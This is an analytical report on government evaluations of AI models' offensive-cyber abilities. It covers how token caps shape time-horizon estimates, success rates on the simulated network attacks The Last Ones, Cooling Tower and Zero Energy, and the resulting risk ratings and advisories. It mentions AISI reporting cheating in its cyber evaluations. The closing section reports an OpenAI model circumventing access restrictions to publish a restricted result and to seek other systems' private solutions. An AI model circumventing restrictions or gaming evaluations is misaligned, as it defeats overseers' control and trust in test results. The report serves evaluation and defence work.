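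The token cap shortens the estimated horizon because any success that would have come after the cap counts as a failure. Long tasks lose the most successes this way, so the estimated success rate falls to 80% at a shorter task length. AISI therefore states the cap as part of the result. For instance, it estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

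### From 2 hours to 14

When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% time horizon of leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

The measured horizons rose six- or sevenfold when the token cap rose 20-fold. Under the power law, if tokens were the only obstacle, the longest solvable task would have become 20 times longer with an exponent of 1, and about 70 times longer with an exponent of 0.7. The smaller increase suggests that models also fail long tasks for reasons a larger budget doesn't fix, such as lacking a necessary skill.

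The 14-hour estimate also depends on extrapolating the fitted curve, because the longest task in AISI's suite in spring 2026 took 12 hours. The 2-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview solved nearly all the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. It may be a point on the trend line for leading models, which those two had exceeded. Both figures are better evidence that the token cap affects the estimates than of what any particular model can do.

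The cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The trend steepens because newer models gain more from a larger budget. In its coverage of the study, the technology news site The Decoder gives the doubling time as 67 to 91 days at the lower cap and 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

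Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. If the horizon doubled every 72 days, it would grow about 34-fold in a year, compared with about 280-fold if it doubled 60% faster, every 45 days. Both estimates could come from the same models on the same tasks, but a government that planned for 34-fold growth would be badly unprepared if the higher estimate were right.

### Doubling times and their weaknesses

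AISI's earlier estimates all used the 2.5-million-token cap. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. That rate is nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

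The mid-2026 study's shorter doubling times suggest a faster trend, but they are not independent evidence, because The Decoder lists GPT-5.5 among the models AISI used.

Two checks support the 4.7-month estimate for the earlier period. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, which was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The two organisations used different tasks and a slightly different selection of models, so their similar results make it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend.

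The estimates for the newest models are much weaker. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. If the experts' guesses about how long these tasks take were too high, the horizons are too long. With the 2.5-million cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. With so few failures on long tasks, the data can't show whether a model's success rate would start to fall at 15 hours or at 50, so the upper end of the error range becomes very large.

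METR has the same difficulty, even with a larger set of tasks. When it updated its suite in January, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Why AISI keeps the low cap

Although the 2.5-million cap hides a lot, AISI says it kept using the cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate time horizons. The cap makes the same tasks harder, which separates the models again and allows comparison with older ones. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure model ability, lists this kind of separation as a reason to hold spending fixed.

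AISI later calculated horizons at 50 million tokens using a penalised fit. Such a fit gives a finite estimate even when a model rarely fails, but the estimate then depends more on the method and less on the data.

A capped horizon also depends on how efficiently a model uses tokens, so it measures something slightly different from capability. McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress of newer models into three parts: solving harder tasks, solving tasks more reliably, and using fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. Across benchmarks the first two mattered most, but on CTFs newer models also used markedly fewer tokens. If a model learns to solve a five-hour task with 2 million tokens instead of 4 million, its horizon under a 2.5-million-token cap goes up, though it could already do the task. If another model becomes able to solve a task that takes 20 million tokens, its capped horizon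 does not change. The 2.5-million-token series is therefore useful for following progress from year to year, but it is a poor estimate of what an attacker with more money could achieve.

METR has proposed a measure, the "expenditure horizon", that avoids choosing one budget. It is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents, based on how much each improves with more spending. METR (2026) tried this on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Applying it to hacking would require data on what experts achieve at many levels of effort, and AISI does not yet have any human timings for most of its tasks.

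### Whether the pattern holds for software

METR's own tests, in which raising the budget to 32 million tokens brought little or no gain, seem to conflict with AISI's results. Task length may explain much of the conflict. If most of METR's tasks can be solved with fewer than 5 million tokens, a larger budget would let agents solve few additional tasks. Short tasks would also explain the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro beyond 16 million tokens. MirrorCode also tests software work, but its tasks take weeks, and agents do make use of far larger budgets on them.

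Findings differ on whether newer models gain more from each extra token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off in every release period it examined. The largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. AISI found steeper gains for newer models on most of its benchmarks. The choice of tasks may again explain part of the difference, since MIRI also found that larger models gained more per token than smaller ones on harder and longer tasks, and AISI's hacking suite contains many of those. AISI's finding is probably the better guide to hacking, but there is less reason to expect steeper gains for newer models in every field.

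### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators want to predict their results from short ones. AISI also wants to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether the number and difficulty of tasks a model can solve have stopped rising as the budget grows.

The most relevant published attempt is by Jorgensen and colleagues, who model each task separately instead of extending the average line. On a single task, the chance of success stays near zero at first, then rises within a fairly narrow range of token budgets. The smooth line for the whole suite is the sum of many such rises at different budgets. With only 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, they could tell successive generations of models apart. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation had five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of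 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 26.75 billion, more than 1,300 times as many.

This is a large saving for an evaluator who wants to know which of two models is stronger. It helps less in finding out what the stronger model can do, because the same analysis found that the new tasks a new model solves are hard to predict.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) estimates whether the likely gain from continuing a run is worth the cost, using the model's results on other tests and its progress in the run so far. A method like this could save evaluators from paying for runs that are unlikely to make further progress.

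Early progress can be a poor guide to later progress, though. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other AI models through further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the agents made about 90% of their improvement in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On competition mathematics, the hardest test, roughly 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents had spent the tokens refining their original strategy when the task needed a different one. A hacking agent that has been progressing steadily could stall in the same way when it meets a new kind of obstacle, and a curve fitted to its earlier progress would not predict the stall.

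Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep lengthening their runs, with cheaper methods as a complement. Longer runs matter most for risk thresholds, which usually concern tasks that earlier models could not do at any budget.

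## The Last Ones: a simulated attack on a weakly defended company

The Last Ones is a cyber range that tests a whole attack rather than the separate skills tested by AISI's puzzles. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections with limited traffic between them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as 32 steps and estimates that they would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

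The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords or other credentials. According to The Decoder, it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI's chart of the results marks nine milestones, from first reconnaissance to full network takeover. An attempt ends when the agent finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

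### The results from April to July 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported that no model had completed the range before.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during training). In May, AISI reported that this checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. An earlier article in The Decoder had reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

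By the summer, four publicly released closed models had finished the simulated attack, the two strongest in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. These figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), in which AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights.

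All these results depend on the large token budget, since no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even 100 million may have been too few, because Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit in April and AISI expected it to improve further with more. Some of its seven failed attempts may therefore have run out of tokens.

Other failures may have had different causes. AISI points out that a record of how far an agent got doesn't show why it stopped. The agent may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan. This matters for prediction because a better scaffold might fix the planning problem without any change to the model.

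The comparison with older models is less even than it looks in AISI's chart. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and GPT-4o had none beyond 10 million. GPT-4o's curve flattens early, so longer runs would probably have improved its results little, but AISI didn't test that.

### Average steps and completed attacks

Much of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three attempts in which Mythos Preview finished the attack. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total and raise its average to 22. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

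A model's average number of steps is a weak guide to how often it completes the attack. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. With ten attempts each, the difference in completions may be luck.

A simple calculation helps to relate the two measures. Suppose every step were equally hard, the agent completed each with probability *p*, and an attempt ended at the first failure. The chance of finishing would be *p*³², and the average number of completed steps would be:

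*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

An average of 22 steps corresponds to a *p* of about 97.6%, and so to finishing about 46% of attempts. The same calculation for the other two models gives the following:

| Model | Average steps | Expected completions in 10 attempts | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

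Chance could explain any one of these shortfalls, but all three models finished less often than their averages suggest. Some steps are probably harder than others. If the later steps are harder, or agents tend to run out of tokens before reaching them, a model can have a fairly good average and almost never finish.

Under the same assumptions, small improvements on each step also raise the completion rate sharply. A model that completes each step 96.3% of the time finishes 30% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 98.4% of the time finishes 60%. This sensitivity makes completions hard to forecast from earlier models' partial results.

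Early progress can mislead in the same way. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model AISI had tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The average number of steps completed is more useful for comparing models that never finish, because their completion rates are all zero. The completion rate is the better guide to whether an agent could take over a whole network unaided. But a model that usually stops at step 18 would still be a danger to a company, because it may already have stolen passwords by then, and a human attacker could continue from there.

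### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to finish, but they are too few to show how often it would. For 3 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true success rate in that range. If the true rate were 65%, the model would succeed three times or fewer in only about 2.5% of such experiments, and if it were 7%, three or more successes would be about equally rare.

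For 6 out of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview might have the same underlying success rate. If they were equally capable, the nine successes in twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time.

The newer checkpoint was probably better, because AISI also found it stronger on other tests, including a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete. But the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence of that by themselves, and they don't show that the success rate doubled. Similarly, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview both finished 3 of 10 attempts, but that doesn't show they were equally good. It also hardly matters whether GPT-5.5 actually finished 2 or 3, since the confidence interval for 2 out of 10 is about 3% to 56%.

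An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each of two models to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 84 runs would cost about $7,100. A newer model might cost several times more, but the expense would still be small for a government institute deciding whether a model has become markedly more dangerous.

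One genuine success is enough to set a lower bound on a model's capability. But in July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one of the newer Mythos checkpoint's six completions relied on a shortcut, the other five would still show that it can finish. Kimi K3 finished only once, so if that run relied on a shortcut, there would be no evidence that it can finish.

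The intervals describe only what would happen if the same model attacked the same simulated network again. More attempts would not show how much success varies from one company to another, because The Last Ones simulates only one company.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Such systems are a type of operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as having seven steps.

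In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the range that includes industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show it couldn't attack such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the range's IT sections before that ability was tested. GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, according to The Decoder.

Any test that arranges its tasks in a chain has this problem. An agent that fails an early task never reaches the later ones, so the test doesn't measure whether it could do them. Evaluators can avoid this by starting some attempts partway along the chain, with the earlier tasks already done. Without such attempts, a model's failure on Cooling Tower is poor evidence that power stations and factories are safe from it.

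The newer Mythos checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI published this result in May, the month after reporting the earlier failure. A forecast for "Mythos Preview" based on the April result would have been wrong within weeks, even though the product's name had not changed. AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, so an evaluation result needs to identify the checkpoint as well as the model.

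Cooling Tower also shows that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. It has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet it remained unsolved for longer. The range's designers decide what counts as a step, and a single step can involve a lot of work.

### Did the puzzles predict the network attack?

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level puzzles and completed The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts. These rates measure different things, so the gap is not surprising. A more informative question is whether models that do equally well on the puzzles also do equally well on The Last Ones.

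Compared with Claude models, two open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones than on the puzzles. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the puzzles at all four levels of difficulty, but on The Last Ones it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, even though Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models for hacking when it was released.

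Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per puzzle didn't correct the error. In AISI's tests, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. This suggests that long attacks require something that short tasks don't measure well, even when they allow plenty of tokens. A government that relied on the puzzles would have overestimated how close open-weight models were to the leading models in carrying out a whole attack.

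AISI treats its range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also made no special effort to optimise its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An unsuitable scaffold may reduce performance more on a long attack than on a short puzzle, so some of the difference may come from AISI's setup.

### From the range to real companies

AISI's lower bound for Mythos Preview covers only small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems where the attacker already has network access. The range simulates a network of this kind, with known weaknesses, so three completed attacks support the lower bound well within those limits.

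It is hard to tell which real companies are "weakly defended" in this sense. The Last Ones has no defensive tools, while even a small business usually runs antivirus software, if only because Windows includes it. Strictly, the result applies to companies with weaker protection than many small firms have. Antivirus software might not have stopped the agent, but we can't tell from a range without it.

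Active defenders could make a larger difference. A security team that notices an intruder can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, and a long attack gives the team many opportunities to notice. If the team had a 5% chance of stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps, the agent would get through all of them about 19% of the time, and a model that finishes 30% of undisturbed attempts would finish only about 6%. With a 1% chance at each step, the same model would still finish about 22%. The effect of defenders therefore depends heavily on their chance of stopping the agent at each step, which can't be estimated from The Last Ones.

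The range also cannot show how cautious an agent could be, because it doesn't penalize actions that would set off alarms. Counting the alarms in AISI's existing runs would help estimate how visible those attacks were. But an agent facing a penalty might work differently, and it might then need more tokens or fail more often.

UK AISI / CAISI mention another difference: the range was deliberately built with an attack path. A determined agent could therefore succeed. A real network may have no complete route for an attacker, so persistence would gain nothing. It may also have several, because companies accumulate forgotten machines and old passwords, so this difference doesn't always make the range easier.

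The joint assessment also gives a reason not to extend the inference to well-maintained software. It tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once, so an agent can evidently take over a vulnerable network without being able to break into a modern browser.

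UK AISI / CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so predicting what these models would do in deployment also requires accounting for the safeguards. Kimi K3's result needs no such adjustment, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Because of these differences, the results of 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 are not an agent's chances of succeeding against a real firm. The missing defences make the figures too high for most companies, while the token limit may make them too low for an attacker willing to spend more. Nobody has measured either effect on this range, so there is no basis for assuming they cancel out.

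### Ranges with active defences

In April 2026, AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, tools that detect attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response. In July, AISI reported that its ranges still lacked such defences.

That month AISI also described an exercise on its own research platform. Its engineers used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing changes, with identical detection systems and defences. According to AISI, every model found problems worth fixing, and some of the work resembled the multi-step attacks in its ranges. The exercise shows that models can find weaknesses in a system with real defences. But because it was a search for mistakes, it gives no completion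 rate to compare with those from The Last Ones.

The nearest result on a range came on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated network with much stronger security controls. The network's machines had automated protection, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that it had no security operations centre and no people or AI responding to incidents, so nobody could act on an alert.

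## Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted route

After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI made several harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI, the main differences from The Last Ones are that the network has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately leave any way in.

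AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the design process included threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how). The aim was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path in such a network by itself, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

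Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy was not guaranteed to contain a complete route for a persistent agent to find, which makes it more like a real network. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable route. A success means that a model found a route the designers and reviewers had overlooked.

### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026.

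| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the range, not attacking it. Measuring how much faster the model is would require timing human attackers on the same network.

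GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate. A model with a true rate of 74% would still succeed twelve times in a row in about one such experiment in 40. The difference between 74% and 100% may not matter much to an attacker. If attempts were independent and a failed one alerted nobody, two attempts at 74% would give a 93% chance of at least one success.

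The gap in success rate between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. If Sol also had 12 attempts, the upper end of its interval would be about 26%, far below the lower end for either Astra model. The two Astra models' success rates are too close to tell apart, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, was nearly three times as fast. Judging by the medians, both cost $10 or $11 an hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

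Every run succeeded, so the cost per success was the average cost of a run, probably a few hundred dollars for either model. Irregular had reported $965 per success for an earlier model on its network challenge.

### What a tighter limit would have hidden

An evaluator who limited each run to 40 hours or $100 would have reported that GPT-6 Astra often fails against a hardened network. Its median of 42.6 hours is the time of its sixth-fastest solve, so the 40-hour limit would have left it with at most 5 successes in 11. The $100 limit would also have left it with at most 5, and GPT-6.2 Astra with at most 6 in 12.

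The costs also give a rough estimate of how many tokens the runs used. On The Last Ones, 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, $168 would buy about 200 million tokens and $429 about 500 million. If the Astra models' tokens cost four times as much, the figures would be about 50 million and 125 million. At either price, GPT-6 Astra's typical solve used more than the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

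GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because, according to Thesis9, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If GPT-6 Astra had improved on Sol by as much as GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra, Sol would typically have needed about five days and $1,100 to solve the range. Much of the apparent jump from no successes to eleven out of eleven would then come from the limit at which the evaluators stopped Sol.

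A capability curve based on completed attacks could not settle this, because a model that never finishes has a flat curve at zero however close it comes to succeeding. The Last Ones solved this problem by giving partial credit for its 32 steps. Partial credit is harder to define on a network without a planned route, since nobody can list the steps in advance. Evaluators could still record broad milestones, such as the first stolen password or the first machine under the agent's control.

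The time available for pre-release testing also limits how long a run can last. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A five-day run would not have fitted into the testing period. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel, but they can't make a single long attempt finish sooner. If pre-release access continues to last only a few days, time could limit evaluations more than money does for models that keep making progress for a week.

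### Experiments and home-made tools

Both Astra models worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI describes the work as "original and experimental security research", which CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also quotes. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when needed.

This way of working may explain why the models could make use of such long runs. AISI had attributed the plateau of older models partly to poor recovery from failure. An agent that treats its approach as a hypothesis has a reason to drop it when an experiment contradicts it, and it learns from the failure.

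Some of the change may be due to the range, though. On earlier ranges, a model could succeed by recognising a known kind of weakness, with little need for original research. Zero Energy also had no internet access, so a model that lacked a tool could not download one. Testing Mythos Preview on the same network would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on this network, which suggests that needing original research does not by itself make a model able to do it.

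The new behaviour is a reason to give less weight to benchmarks of known flaws when predicting what a model will do in deployment. These benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a weakness that somebody has already pointed out. A model could get much better at deciding where to look with hardly any change in its score.

### A head start and no security team

AISI misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI treats the results as starting from "assumed compromise", meaning that an attacker already has a foothold inside the network. The results are therefore not evidence that the models could have broken in from outside.

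The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where agents also began inside the network without credentials. It leaves some doubt about the claim that the models beat a hardened design. Real networks contain accidental openings too, but a route that depended on this one would be weak evidence about a network without it. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately.

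According to Thesis9, no security team was watching the network, so the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

If defenders were present, the difference in speed between the two Astra models would matter much more. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of catching the agent in each hour. An attack of 42.6 hours would go undetected about 11% of the time, an attack of 15.4 hours about 45%, and one as fast as the best run about 76%. Two models with the same perfect score would then have very different chances of going undetected. Real detection also depends on what an intruder does, and an agent that tried to stay hidden might work more slowly.

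Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. The lack of internet access probably made the task harder than a real attack, since real attackers can look things up and download software.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the released product. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Approved security professionals can get monitored access to a more permissive version through a programme called Daybreak. That version is closer to the model AISI tested, but still not the same.

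AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than it has reported. That description is fair for a quiet network where the models have a foothold, but the results set no floor for a defended network, because any success rate there, including zero, would be compatible with what AISI observed.

### Why AISI expected the range to last

AISI meant Zero Energy to stay challenging for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The speed of progress caught the institute off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

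The expectation was reasonable when work on the range began. AISI built its harder ranges after April and was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on this one by 10 November, so the five-month build must have started between April and June. The best model AISI had tested by then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Because it often failed against these weakly defended networks, it did not seem close to beating a well-defended one every time.

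But the models were improving while AISI was building the range, and AISI's published trends imply very different amounts of improvement over those five months. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would roughly double during the build. If it doubled every 40 to 50 days, as The Decoder reports for the 50-million-token cap, it would grow 8- to 14-fold. A range that seemed far too hard for models under the first trend could be well within their ability under the second by the time it was ready. AISI had also described the April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, so it had recently seen models exceed the trend.

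Even with the right trend, an evaluator could not have forecast when a model would solve Zero Energy, because that requires knowing how difficult the range is on the same scale as the trend. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a precise number on the difference. The Last Ones was estimated to take a human 20 hours, but a similar estimate for Zero Energy would be hard to make before anybody had found a route through it.

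Later tests of GPT-6 Astra itself gave better warning. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own testing, the model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser flaws, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also measured a sharp increase in cyber capability. Anyone who had read these results would have expected GPT-6 Astra to do much better than Sol on a hardened network, but would have had less reason to expect eleven successes in eleven runs, because finding a flaw in one program is only part of attacking a whole network.

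So AISI could have seen from earlier results that the range might not last, but could not have predicted how completely it would fail. Completion rates on long attacks tend to change abruptly. In the simple model of equally hard steps, an agent that completes each of 30 steps 85% of the time finishes fewer than 1% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 99.5% of the time finishes 86%. An evaluator who looked only at completed attacks would see almost no change for a long time, and then see models beat the range within one or two releases.

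It is also hard to learn from AISI's expectation, because "a lot longer" has no date or probability attached. If AISI had recorded in June a 20% chance that some model would solve the range by December, the result would count against that estimate by a known amount. A series of such forecasts would show whether AISI is usually too cautious or was unlucky this time. Its repeated upward revisions suggest it is usually too cautious.

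### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already assessed the Astra models under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which ranks cyber risk as "High" or "Critical" depending on what a model can do. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, its first model for which this was the case. By Astra's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and to GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that AISI's test did not include.

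AISI believes its results support the rating. They are relevant to one of the rating's two criteria, that a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The models were given only the general goal of compromising the company's network, and they found routes that nobody had planned.

The criterion concerns what a model is able to do, so a few genuine successes would have supported this conclusion nearly as well as the perfect score of 23. The conclusion is weakest in treating Zero Energy as a hardened target. Experts had reviewed the network's design and it had automated protection, but it also had a configuration mistake and no one to respond to alarms. A bank or a power company would be unlikely to call a network hardened if it had no security team. AISI's result is good evidence that the Astra models can defeat a well-designed network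 that has no active defence, but weaker evidence that they can defeat the critical systems the threshold is meant to protect.

Still, OpenAI's rating, which relied largely on trials against individual pieces of software, held up when AISI, an outside body, tested the model on a whole network. This is a reason for developers to combine several kinds of evidence when they judge whether a model meets a threshold, although the evaluators controlled the conditions in both tests.

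### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its own assessment on the same day as AISI's results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. Haigh thinks it possible, even likely, that the latest models could breach the networks of some British organisations, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* (陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

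This is a prediction about real networks, and it goes further than AISI's. Haigh bases it on the level of security the NCSC usually sees in companies, which can't be learned from a cyber range. If many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, a model that beats Zero Energy should be able to beat some of them, even if security teams stop it elsewhere. The evidence can support this claim because the claim covers only some organisations and doesn't estimate how many there are or how often an attack would succeed.

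The NCSC's other forecast is less certain. Citing AISI, it says open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading closed ones, so models that anyone can download would probably have similar attack abilities in 2027, with safeguards that users can remove. Four to six months after GPT-6 Astra's September release would be January to March. Results on The Last Ones are mixed evidence for this forecast. Kimi K3 finished the range by July, only about three months after Mythos Preview, but in just one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on it than expected from their puzzle scores. If the four-to-six-month estimate is based mainly on shorter tasks, open-weight models may take longer to match the Astra models on an attack that requires many hours of original research.

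Haigh's advice would be the same even if that date were wrong. The NCSC regards risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It wants organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix newly found flaws within hours, and retire old systems they can no longer maintain. Haigh says these measures are not new, but organisations now need to carry them out more urgently.

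## A long-running OpenAI model that kept trying

AISI told GPT-6 Astra to attack Zero Energy, and the model typically worked for more than 40 hours before it succeeded. A model that can work for that long can also cause trouble when nobody has asked for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when its staff began using a general-purpose model trained to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

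OpenAI used the model internally on a limited, monitored basis. In the cases it describes, the model got past restrictions on what it could reach, once to publish a result meant only for colleagues and once to try to obtain other systems' private solutions. Earlier models, according to OpenAI, would "simply stop and return to the user" when they met such a restriction. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of circumvention, and the company paused access. This is the most direct public case of deployment exposing a gap in a developer's tests.

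### What "keeps trying" can mean

An agent is persistent if it keeps working productively, or looks for other routes, after an obstacle where earlier models stopped. People also use "keeps trying" to mean other things, and the differences matter for prediction.

They may mean that its success rate, averaged over many attempts, keeps rising with the token budget. An agent could show that rise without ever having to recover from a setback, for example by correctly writing a long program one file after another.

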